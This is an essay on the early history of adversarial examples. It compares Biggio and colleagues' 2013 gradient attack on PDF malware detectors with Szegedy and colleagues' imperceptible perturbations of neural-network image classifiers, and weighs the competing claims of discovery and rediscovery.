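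Future attacks may be stronger than the strongest one seen so far. Biggio and colleagues tested ten ways of combining face and fingerprint scores, and in three of them the login accepted the new fake fingerprints slightly more often than the simulated strong fakes, though the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. For a login with a fixed threshold, a perfect fake is a safer upper limit, as long as fakes do not match a client's template better than the client does.

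Even a valid bound may be a poor guide to design. The login designed for perfect fakes performed badly against actual fakes because its designers had treated the bound as a forecast. To choose between two systems for ordinary use, designers also need to know how each performs against the attacks it is likely to face.

### Whether the attacker model can include real constraints

The framework paper includes constraints from the application in its description of the attacker's capability, so the framework can already accommodate the realistic rules that Gilmer and colleagues demand. For example, a designer can describe someone pirating a boxing match by allowing cropping and refilming and requiring only that people can still follow the match.

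The reply works where designers know the constraints well, as they do for adding content to PDF files. In a less familiar application, designers can use the framework to record the constraints, but they still have to discover them.

The attacker's effort is harder to simulate. A limit on the number of changed words doesn't account for how long she needs to find them, or whether she could reach her goal without fooling the classifier. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) found that attackers have methods other than adversarial examples. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues point out that researchers often study models in isolation, although in practice models are parts of larger systems.

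One working group at Dagstuhl tried to agree on how to measure the effort an attack takes. Its members listed computing power, the attacker's knowledge and the need to open new accounts after a service blocks old ones, but settled on the number of queries as the most useful measure in most cases because the others were hard to quantify. Two members, David Freeman of Facebook and Kevin Roundy of NortonLifeLock, also co-wrote *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, which argues that counting queries is not enough. The contest supports that view, since the number of queries did not reflect how long each team took.

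### Attacks that nobody has modelled

Biggio and Roli accept that no attacker model can cover everything. They borrow a distinction between "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns" from Donald Rumsfeld, a former US defence secretary. A spam filter's designer who knows that spammers will misspell words, but not which ones, faces a known unknown and can simulate it. Before spammers first put their text in pictures, that attack was an unknown unknown to a designer who thought only about words. Biggio and Roli call unknown unknowns the real threat in many security problems and admit that they are unpredictable.

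One of their remedies is to detect unfamiliar inputs and ask a person to decide, as the iCub robot could. With the phishing detector, experts could examine pages unlike any the detector had seen, but they had thousands to check in a single month. The method also fails whenever a classifier is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar input.

Barth and colleagues' work suggests that reacting to attacks can fill some of the gap. Biggio and Roli recommend honeypots, deliberately vulnerable online services that attract new spam and malware for defenders to study. A honeypot can reveal an attack that no designer imagined, but only after someone has started using that attack.

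They also propose developing better ways to explain a classifier's decisions, so that designers can judge whether to trust it on unfamiliar inputs. But Konrad Rieck, an organiser of the Dagstuhl seminar, warned that different methods can give conflicting explanations of the same decision, and that some produce plausible explanations even for random models. An attacker may also be able to manipulate the explanation along with the decision, and so mislead the expert who checks it.

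## The two findings of 2013 compared

Three months after Biggio and colleagues presented their gradient attack on PDF detectors, a team of seven led by Christian Szegedy of Google reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that deep neural networks misclassified photographs after changes too slight for anyone to notice. They called the altered images "adversarial examples". Both groups used the gradient to decide how to change an input, but they solved different optimization problems because they were asking different questions.

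### What Szegedy and colleagues were looking for

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports two surprising findings about what deep networks learn. The first concerns hidden units. Researchers often interpreted a unit by collecting the images that activated it most strongly and looking for what they had in common. Szegedy and colleagues did the same with random combinations of units and found groups of images that seemed just as meaningful. They concluded that the information is in the layer as a whole and that single units have no special role.

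The second surprise was the adversarial examples. According to Biggio and Roli, the researchers wanted to see which characteristics of an object mattered to a network, so they looked for the smallest change that would make it recognise something else. They expected the background or the object's shape to change, but the altered picture looked the same as the original.

This contradicted a common assumption about image classifiers, that an image very close to a correctly classified one will get the same label. The assumption seemed safe because these networks classified new photographs so well.

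### Searching for the smallest change

For an image x and a wrong label l of their choice, the researchers wanted the change r that solves

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

Here f gives the network's label, m is the number of pixel values, and ‖r‖₂ is the straight-line distance between the two images. The second condition keeps every pixel between black (0) and white (1). In the Cagliari group's terms, the attack is error-specific because it targets a particular class, l.

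The condition f(x + r) = l is hard to work with, since it is either met or not and gives no hint of how close an image is to meeting it. The researchers therefore solved an easier problem:

minimise c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

The loss is small when the network confidently assigns the label l, and c is the weight given to the size of the change to the image. If c is very large, the best choice is to change almost nothing, and the label stays the same. If c is small, the image changes more than it needs to. The researchers tried different values of c to find a small change that still produced the label l.

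Szegedy and colleagues solved each optimization problem with L-BFGS, a standard method that uses the gradient and an estimate of how the gradient changes. It can stop at a local minimum, so the distances in the paper are upper limits on the true minimum distances. The choice of algorithm matters little to the comparison, since Biggio and colleagues mention BFGS in their chapter on SVMs as an alternative to their gradient descent.

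### How small the changes were

The researchers tested two large networks and several small classifiers that they trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. One of the large networks was AlexNet, which sorted ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. The other had about a billion parameters and had learned from ten million unlabelled YouTube images, and the researchers added a classifier that recognised cars. For every network and image they tried, they found an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original.

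They measured the size of a change by

√( Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² / n )

where n is the number of pixels. This is a kind of average change per pixel. On MNIST, the average change needed to get every training image misclassified was as follows:

| Classifier | Error on ordinary test images | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak regularisation | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, very strong regularisation | 20% | 0.14 |
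| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.6% | 0.058 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.5% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder with 400 units | 1.9% | 0.086 |

(An autoencoder is a network that learns features by reconstructing its own input.)

A change of 0.058 is about 15 steps on a grey scale of 255. For AlexNet, the average change over 64 photographs was 0.0065, or less than two steps, and the network labelled all the altered photographs in the paper's illustration "ostrich". The photographs were much more striking than the digits partly because a photograph has far more pixels, so the same total change can be spread more thinly.

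The table also shows that the weakly regularised linear classifier failed after almost the same amount of change as the networks with hidden layers, so the problem was not unique to deep networks.

### Whether the changes fooled other networks

An obvious explanation was that each network had overfitted, learning accidental details of its own training data. If so, a different network should have different weaknesses, so Szegedy and colleagues tested each classifier's adversarial examples on the others.

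Some of the results are weak evidence of transfer. The strongly regularised linear classifier misclassified 21.1% of the examples prepared on the network with 100 units per layer, but it already misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered images. The clearest evidence comes from the two networks with hidden layers, which made no errors on the unaltered training images. The larger network misclassified 6.6% of the examples prepared on the smaller one, and the smaller network misclassified 20.3% of those prepared on the larger one. Neither network made errors on images altered with random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a larger change than either attack made.

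The second test changed the training data as well. The researchers split MNIST's 60,000 training images into halves. They trained networks A and B, which had different numbers of hidden units, on the first half. They trained network C, which had the same design as A, on the second half. All three misclassified about 2% of ordinary test images. The researchers then attacked the test images, first with the smallest changes they could find (about 0.06) and then with the same changes magnified to 0.1.

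| Prepared on | Tested on | Error with smallest changes | Error with magnified changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 26.2% | 98% |
| B | A | 6.3% | 96% |
| A | C | 5.9% | 43% |
| C | A | 8.2% | 27% |
| B | C | 5.1% | 22% |
| C | B | 8.2% | 50% |
| Random noise of the same size | A, B or C | 2.2–2.6% | 2.6–2.8% |

Overfitting to one half of the data cannot be the whole explanation, because adversarial examples made for network A fooled network C, which was trained on the other half, more often than noise did. But at their smallest size, these examples seldom transferred between networks trained on different halves. When magnified, they transferred much more often, while noise of the same size still had almost no effect, so the direction of the change mattered as well as its size.

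### The two papers point by point

| | Biggio and colleagues | Szegedy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | To test whether attackers could evade security classifiers | To understand what deep networks learn |
| Objective | The most confident error within a limit on change | The smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label |
| Classifiers | SVMs and networks with one hidden layer | Linear classifiers, small networks and large deep networks |
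| Data | PDF files, and a demonstration on handwritten 3s and 7s | Handwritten digits, photographs and YouTube images |
| Measure of change | Total change, such as the number of added keywords | Straight-line distance |
| Visibility | Unrestricted, and noticeable in the altered digits | Hard to see, or invisible |
| Attacker's knowledge | Perfect or limited, as stated in an attacker model | No attacker model, but the search needs the whole network |
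| Transfer | To a classifier of the same kind trained on other data | Between designs and between training sets |
| Explanation | Classifiers give arbitrary scores where training data are scarce | Rare "pockets" of error lie close to ordinary images |

The difference in visibility comes from the aims of the two papers more than from the amount of change. In the digit demonstration, Biggio and colleagues allowed a total change of 5,000 grey levels. On Szegedy's measure, this could be from 6 to 40 grey levels per pixel, depending on how evenly the attacker spreads it, and Szegedy's digits needed about 15. But Biggio's attack continued after the classifier had labelled the 3 a 7, and its objective did not reward faint changes.

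Szegedy and colleagues did not describe an attacker, but their transfer tests correspond to what the Cagliari group called limited knowledge. Goodfellow, one of the seven co-authors on Szegedy's paper, credits it with the first observation of transfer in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018). The Cagliari group's PDF experiment had already used surrogate classifiers trained on other data, but unlike Szegedy's paper, it did not test transfer between different kinds of classifier.

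Both papers use the term "blind spots", but the Cagliari group's lie far from the training data, while Szegedy and colleagues found theirs right next to ordinary images. They suggested that such examples might be like the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every point on a line even though a point picked at random is almost never rational. This would explain why ordinary tests missed adversarial examples, but the researchers admitted that they did not really know how common they were.

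They also calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet could magnify a small change. The limits ranged from 2.75 for the first layer to 11 for the fifth, and multiplying all eight gives nearly 800,000. The real magnification may be far smaller, because when one layer magnifies a change as much as possible, the next usually does not. A small enough combined limit would rule out adversarial examples, but a large one does not prove that they exist.

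The linear classifiers have flat boundaries and no hidden layers, so neither pockets nor layers can explain their failure. Many small changes that all push the score in the same direction are enough to cause it. In *What are adversarial examples?*, a set of notes on a lecture by Goodfellow, Chadha (2020) reports that Goodfellow later applied this reasoning to deep networks too, because their outputs are close to linear functions of their inputs over much of their range.

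Both groups thought of training on the altered inputs. Biggio and colleagues only suggested it, as a way to make a classifier more secure. Szegedy and colleagues tried it on a small MNIST network and reduced its error on ordinary digits from 1.6% to below 1.2%. They hoped to improve accuracy and did not report whether the network had become harder to attack.

### Distance and damage with a single feature

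The SVM with one feature from the section on gradient attacks shows how the two objectives differ. Its discriminant function is

g(x) = exp(−x²) − exp(−(x − 2)²)

and it labels a sample malicious if g is zero or more, so the boundary is at x = 1. The attacker starts at x = 0.5.

A minimum-distance attack asks how far she has to go. The answer is 0.5, and the attack ends just past the boundary, where g is barely negative. A maximum-confidence attack instead takes a limit on the change and asks how low g can go. The answer depends on the limit:

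| Limit on change | Best x | g(x) | Evades at threshold 0 | Evades at threshold −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.15 | No | No |
| 0.6 | 1.1 | −0.15 | Yes | No |
| 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.67 | Yes | Yes |

The last column shows the result when the designer makes the classifier stricter by flagging every sample with a score of −0.3 or more. The classifier now catches the sample from the minimum-distance attack, but the attacker who used a limit of 1.0 still evades it. The same applies if the attacker prepared her attack on a surrogate. If the surrogate's boundary is at 1 and the real classifier's is at 1.1, a sample just past 1 fails but one at 1.5 succeeds.

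For a fixed threshold and a known classifier, though, the distance of 0.5 alone determines the fourth column, because the attacker fails with any limit below 0.5 and succeeds with any limit above it. The maximum-confidence attack also shows by what margin she succeeds.

### Whether smallest changes are the wrong tool

Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. They accept such examples as a way to study how sensitive a classifier is, but argue that a security evaluation should assume an attacker who makes the largest change she can. If six added keywords bring a malicious file's score just below the detection threshold, an attacker who can add 50 has no reason to stop at six.

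Szegedy's own figures on transfer support them. A designer who tested network C only with the smallest changes that fooled network A would have measured an error of 5.9%, but magnifying those changes by about two-thirds raised the error to 43%. An attacker who does not know the exact classifier would therefore be foolish to use the smallest change that works on her surrogate.

Their second argument is that minimally perturbed examples give guarantees only against an average amount of change. This is a fair criticism of reporting averages, which Szegedy and colleagues did. Suppose three malicious files need 1, 1 and 10 changes to evade one detector, and 3 each to evade another. The averages are 4 and 3, so the first detector looks safer. But an attacker limited to two changes gets two of the three files past the first detector and none past the second.

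However, averaging the distances causes this problem. A designer who keeps the distance for each file, as Scionis and colleagues did for images, can plot the whole security evaluation curve by counting the files within each limit. If both attacks are exact and the threshold is fixed, this curve is identical to the one from maximum-confidence attacks, and it requires only one search per file instead of one for each limit.

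Biggio and Roli also point out that Carlini and Wagner used high-confidence attacks to defeat several defences that had resisted minimally perturbed examples. Carlini and Wagner's method combines the two objectives by searching for the smallest change that gives the wrong class a chosen lead over the others. In the one-feature example, requiring a score of −0.3 would raise the smallest change needed from 0.5 to about 0.71.

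Interest in small changes predates deep learning. In 2005 Lowd and Meek studied a spammer who looks for the message that evades the filter with the least change from the one she wants to send. A minimum-distance attack is a reasonable model of that spammer if she can test messages on the real filter, but a poor model of an attacker who gets one attempt at a classifier she has never seen.

### The dates

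| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23–27 September 2013 | ECML PKDD, the machine-learning conference in Prague whose proceedings contain the paper by Biggio and colleagues |
| 21 December 2013 | Szegedy and colleagues post their paper on arXiv, a public server for preprints |
| 30 January 2014 | Biggio and colleagues post their chapter on SVMs there |
| 14–16 April 2014 | The ICLR conference in Banff, Canada, which had accepted the paper by Szegedy and colleagues |
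| 2017 | Biggio and colleagues post their 2013 conference paper on arXiv |

The Cagliari paper came out about three months before the other paper if preprints count, and nearly seven months before it if only conference publication counts. The gap can look like a year because people often cite the two papers as 2013 and 2014.

Work on the two findings may have begun in a different order from their publication. Goodfellow calls the findings concurrent and says that his earliest written record of Szegedy's work is an email from 2012. In the Scale AI interview *Christian Szegedy*, Szegedy recalls that he had the examples "lying in my drawer". Biggio and Roli trace their idea to reading Šrndić and Laskov's 2013 paper on the PDF detector.

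The order was reversed on arXiv, where many deep-learning researchers looked for new work. Szegedy's paper appeared there 40 days before the Cagliari group's chapter, which describes the same gradient attack as the conference paper and repeats the demonstration on handwritten digits. Between 2014 and 2017, someone who searched only arXiv could have found the method, but in a chapter whose title mentions support vector machines and not neural networks.

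## Whether adversarial examples were discovered or rediscovered

Biggio and Roli argue in *Wild Patterns* that deep-learning researchers rediscovered much of what the older field already knew. Their argument combines three claims that need separate evidence:

- Research on attacks against machine learning began well before 2014.
- Biggio and colleagues published gradient-based evasion before Szegedy and colleagues did.
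- After 2014, deep-learning researchers found again several things that security researchers already knew.

A reader could accept all three and still think that Szegedy and colleagues discovered something new in 2013.

### When the research began

Biggio and Roli trace the field to *Adversarial Classification*, a 2004 paper by Dalvi and colleagues, and to Lowd and Meek's work soon afterwards. Both teams studied how a spammer could get past a linear filter with few changes to a message. Dalvi and colleagues also proposed a filter that took the spammer's response into account. Earlier, Matsumoto and colleagues had fooled fingerprint readers with fakes made of plastic-like materials.

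In an October 2025 keynote, Biggio illustrated the early attacks with a stock advertisement from 2007. The spammer writes "St4rt" and "b4ng" and adds the innocent word "campus". These changes get the email past a linear filter while keeping it readable to people.

Biggio and Roli cite eleven papers that, in their view, implicitly date the field from 2014. Eight are about computer security and three about computer vision, so security researchers had overlooked the older work too. Some authors have since given the later date explicitly. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) dates the start of research on adversarial attacks and defences to Szegedy's finding, although it also mentions early studies of SVMs and decision trees.

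Biggio and Roli are right about when the field began. By 2014, researchers had attacked spam filters, classified the types of attack and set up a yearly workshop. Other surveys agree, including *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) and *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020).

### Who published gradient-based evasion first

Goodfellow accepts that the Cagliari paper was published first. But his email suggests that Szegedy already had his examples in 2012. If so, Szegedy was not rediscovering the result, because nobody had published it yet. Goodfellow mentions the email but does not reproduce it, so this part of the history depends on his account.

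Biggio and Roli do not dispute that the two findings were independent. They call them a "parallel discovery" that started from different premises, and mostly speak of rediscovery when describing later work by deep-learning researchers.

One of the Cagliari group's smaller priority claims is doubtful. Biggio's keynote slides and *Wild Patterns* both describe the classifier in the digit demonstration as nonlinear, but the 2013 paper describes a linear SVM. If the paper is correct, Szegedy and colleagues reported fooling nonlinear digit classifiers before the Cagliari group did. The Cagliari group still published the first gradient attack on nonlinear classifiers, in its PDF experiment.

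### Testing the later rediscoveries

The timeline in *Wild Patterns* places security research beside deep-learning research and joins related findings with dashed lines. Biggio and Roli date each finding by its peer-reviewed publication, which puts Szegedy's paper in 2014. Biggio showed an updated version of the timeline in his keynote. The table below assesses the main parallels in the timeline and the accompanying text.

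| Idea | Security research | Deep-learning research | How closely they match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the smallest change that evades a classifier | Dalvi and colleagues; Lowd and Meek | Szegedy and colleagues | The earlier work is a special case, limited to linear classifiers |
| Using the gradient to alter an input | Biggio and colleagues | Szegedy and colleagues | Similar methods with different objectives |
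| Taking repeated steps and projecting back inside a limit | Biggio and colleagues | Kurakin and colleagues; Madry and colleagues | Essentially the same method |
| Attacking through a surrogate | Biggio and colleagues | Papernot and colleagues | The earlier attacker needed more knowledge |
| Seeking a confident error | Biggio and colleagues | Carlini and Wagner | Similar aims with different formulas |
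| Training on simulated attacks | Dalvi and colleagues | Szegedy, Goodfellow, Madry and their colleagues | Similar idea, with new results |

The use of repeated gradient steps is the clearest case of rediscovery. In 2016 Kurakin and colleagues attacked image classifiers with the same loop of gradient steps and projections as the 2013 attack. Madry and colleagues later improved the method by adding random noise to the starting image.

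The attacks differ mainly in how they limit the change. Suppose an attacker has changed two pixels by 6 and 2, and the limit is 4. If the limit applies to the straight-line distance, she shrinks both changes by the same factor, to about 3.8 and 1.3. If it applies to each pixel separately, as in Kurakin's attack, she cuts the first change to 4 and leaves the second alone. The method is otherwise the same, and it was a standard optimization technique long before 2013, so deep-learning researchers did not need the Cagliari paper to find it.

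The basic idea of using a surrogate was old, but Papernot and colleagues showed that it worked with much less knowledge. Unlike the Cagliari attacker, theirs did not need to know what kind of algorithm the real classifier used. She built up her surrogate by training it on the real classifier's answers to carefully chosen queries.

Biggio and Roli are inconsistent about who first demonstrated transfer. In one passage they credit the 2013 paper with showing transfer between learning algorithms, which is wrong. In another they correctly limit the claim to classifiers that use the same algorithm but different training data, which is what the PDF experiment tested.

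The parallel between Dalvi's defence and adversarial training is looser. Biggio and Roli describe the defence as repeatedly retraining the classifier on simulated attacks, and consider this "not very different" from adversarial training. But the updated timeline lists Madry and colleagues as the first to use adversarial training successfully against many attack algorithms. Deep-learning researchers may have rediscovered the idea, but security researchers had not already made it work against that range of attacks.

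Biggio and Roli have a stronger case when they object that adversarial examples were still being presented as a new threat to malware detectors in 2017, four years after the PDF experiment. The classifiers were of the same general kind as in that experiment and the attacker had the same goal, so the vulnerability was not new.

### The case for a discovery

The most surprising part of Szegedy's finding was that networks that classified new photographs very well failed on copies that looked unchanged, and none of these parallels covers that. A person who reads "b4ng", for example, can see that someone has altered the word. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018) uses the word "re-discovered" for the work of Szegedy and Goodfellow, but calls it "particularly intriguing" that such effective changes were imperceptible.

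Goodfellow attributes the timing to classifiers' accuracy. Machine learning used to be difficult even when the test data resembled the training data, so "mistakes were the rule, not the exception". Around 2013, networks reached human-level scores on several benchmarks, and after that a mistake on an almost identical image needed an explanation.

This is a good explanation of why computer-vision researchers became interested when they did. It applies less well to security, where spam filters and malware detectors already made few mistakes on ordinary data and researchers had been studying how to fool them for nearly ten years.

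Security researchers used surrogate models to simulate an attacker with limited knowledge. Szegedy and colleagues instead used transfer to study the networks themselves, and concluded that the errors were "not a random artifact of learning".

Earlier researchers had some of the mathematics they needed to predict the finding. An attacker who changes every feature of a linear classifier by ε can lower its score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If ε is 0.005 and the average absolute weight is 0.01, she can lower the score by 0.05 when there are 1,000 features and by 7.5 when there are 150,000, about the number of colour values in a small photograph. Changes that are individually invisible can therefore add up to a large effect if the weights don't become much smaller as the number of features grows.

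Applying this to deep networks required another step, because they are not linear. The Cagliari group also had a different explanation, based on regions far from the training data. Biggio and Roli themselves write that the result came "quite surprisingly" and call it a discovery.

### How the answer depends on the definition

Goodfellow says he coined the term "adversarial examples" while helping to write Szegedy's paper, where it referred to images with small or imperceptible changes. By 2018 he thought the term had no standard definition, and he preferred one that covers any input an attacker has designed to cause a model to make a mistake.

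This broader definition has no limit on the size of the change, and the attacker need not start from an existing input. Goodfellow's example is a photograph he took of an apple in a mesh bag, after looking for a strange setting that would fool a vision model. The model tagged the photograph only as "material". The definition also includes inputs that fail to fool the model. Otherwise the error rate on adversarial examples would always be 100%, and nobody could use it to compare defences.

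Different definitions give different answers about who came first:

| What counts as an adversarial example | Early examples | What happened in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Any input designed to cause an error | Spammers' disguised words; Matsumoto's fake fingerprints | Researchers found more powerful ways to make them |
| An input altered by a systematic search for a way past the classifier | The attacks on linear spam filters of 2004 and 2005 | Researchers extended the search to nonlinear classifiers |
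| An input altered by following the classifier's gradient | The Cagliari group's PDF attack | Two groups found the method independently |
| An image altered too slightly for people to notice | The photographs of Szegedy and colleagues | Szegedy and colleagues discovered them |

Goodfellow's preferred definition undermines any claim that his team discovered adversarial examples, because spammers were making them before researchers studied the problem. The narrow definition supports the claim but leaves out most of the attacks that matter for security.

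Surveys differ on how to define adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) treats "adversarial classification", "evasion attack" and "adversarial examples" as equivalent terms, but notes that the early work might let an attacker change every character in an email, while later work would allow perhaps a few. An earlier survey with the same main title, *Adversarial Examples* (2017), credits Biggio and colleagues with first trying a gradient-based approach, but says they allowed "more freedom to modify the data" than deep-learning researchers did.

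The choice of definition also does not depend neatly on an author's field. In *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection*, Biggio and two colleagues use "adversarial examples" to mean minimally changed images, although Biggio uses the term elsewhere for evasion in general.

By 2018 Goodfellow and the Cagliari group agreed that adversarial examples did not have to involve small changes. Goodfellow called it a "common misconception" that researchers want imperceptible changes. In his view, they limit the change so that they know the right answer without asking a person to check it. A slightly altered picture of a cup is still a picture of a cup, so they can reuse the original label.

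The change in usage cannot settle who discovered adversarial examples. Goodfellow's broader definition includes attacks from 2004, but those attacks had not shown that deep networks misclassify altered images that look unchanged. The question has a clearer answer when it is about a particular effect rather than the whole category.

### How later sources assign credit

In its taxonomy of attacks, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates early evasion attacks to 1988 and 2004. It says that Biggio's and Szegedy's groups "independently discovered" how to use gradient optimization for such attacks in 2013, and credits Szegedy and colleagues with the term "adversarial examples".

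Two details of NIST's account are questionable. The 1988 paper, by Kearns and Li, is about malicious errors in training data, so it is a forerunner of work on poisoning. NIST also describes both 2013 methods as requiring full access to the model, and cites Papernot and colleagues for the use of substitute models. This omits the Cagliari group's experiment with substitute models, which is one of the group's better claims to priority.

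Severi and Oprea (2021), in their university course notes *CY 7790, Lecture 5*, also treat the two papers as simultaneous. They describe these as the first papers to find that classifiers are not resilient to small manipulations of their inputs. That claim is too broad, because Lowd and Meek had already shown this for linear spam filters. Course slides from the University of Washington credit only Szegedy and colleagues, with the words "first reported".

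Goodfellow was teaching the older history before Biggio and Roli published their complaint. A slide from Goodfellow's (2016) Berkeley lecture lists Dalvi's attack on a spam filter, then Biggio's on neural networks, then Szegedy's imperceptible changes to photographs. Goodfellow (2017) used the same list in a talk the following September. Goodfellow, one of the most prominent deep-learning researchers, did not overlook the security literature, though others in the field may often have done so.

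Conference prizes are weaker evidence, because committees award them for lasting influence and usually consider only their own conference's papers. None of the three committees below was choosing between the two evasion papers. AIhub's *#ICML2022 Test of Time award announced* (2022) reports that the International Conference on Machine Learning gave the award to Biggio, Nelson and Laskov for their 2012 paper on poisoning SVMs. ECML PKDD (2023), which published the evasion paper, gave its award for 2013 to a paper on precision-recall curves. ICLR (2024) named Szegedy's paper runner-up for its first such award, saying that the idea "helped spawn the area" of adversarial attacks and defences.

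The Cagliari group has described its role in several ways. Biggio (2022), in *AI Security*, put both 2013 papers under the heading "Adversarial Examples". The next year, Demontis, Pintor and colleagues, in *AI Security and Safety*, wrote that their team was the first to demonstrate gradient-based evasion, "also known as adversarial examples". But in their slides for the same conference, Demontis and colleagues dated the attack "one year before adversarial examples". These last two descriptions are incompatible, because if the two terms name the same attack, one cannot have come a year before the other. The slides also overstate the gap, which was shorter than a year.

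Biggio's 2025 keynote also contains both versions of the history. On one slide he writes that Szegedy and colleagues "independently re-discovered" adversarial examples, but another slide is titled "The Discovery of Adversarial Examples". He also divides the field's first two decades into before and after adversarial examples, which seems a fair description of Szegedy's influence, whoever discovered them first.

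### What the separation cost

*Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* says that researchers in recent work on deep networks seemed unaware of earlier research and lost important perspective as a result. This plausibly led to wasted work, but the evidence is a few individual cases.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi presented Szegedy's paper to a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University in November 2014. In his slides, later posted as *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, he asked what adversarial examples would look like for other classifiers and suggested that someone should try an SVM. Biggio and colleagues had attacked SVMs more than a year earlier, and their chapter on the subject had been online since January.

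Their work would have answered only part of his question, because it did not show whether an SVM with an RBF kernel would also fail on images that looked the same to people.

Distillation, the defence that attacks on surrogates defeated, is another possible example. Papernot and colleagues might have found the weakness before publishing if they had tested it with the 2013 surrogate method. The timeline in *Wild Patterns* lists the defence in 2016 and their own successful surrogate attack on it in 2017, so the delay was about a year by publication date. Knowing about the Cagliari paper would not necessarily have prevented the delay.

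The separation may also have had a benefit. Few attackers need a change that nobody can see, so security researchers had less reason than Szegedy and colleagues to look for one.
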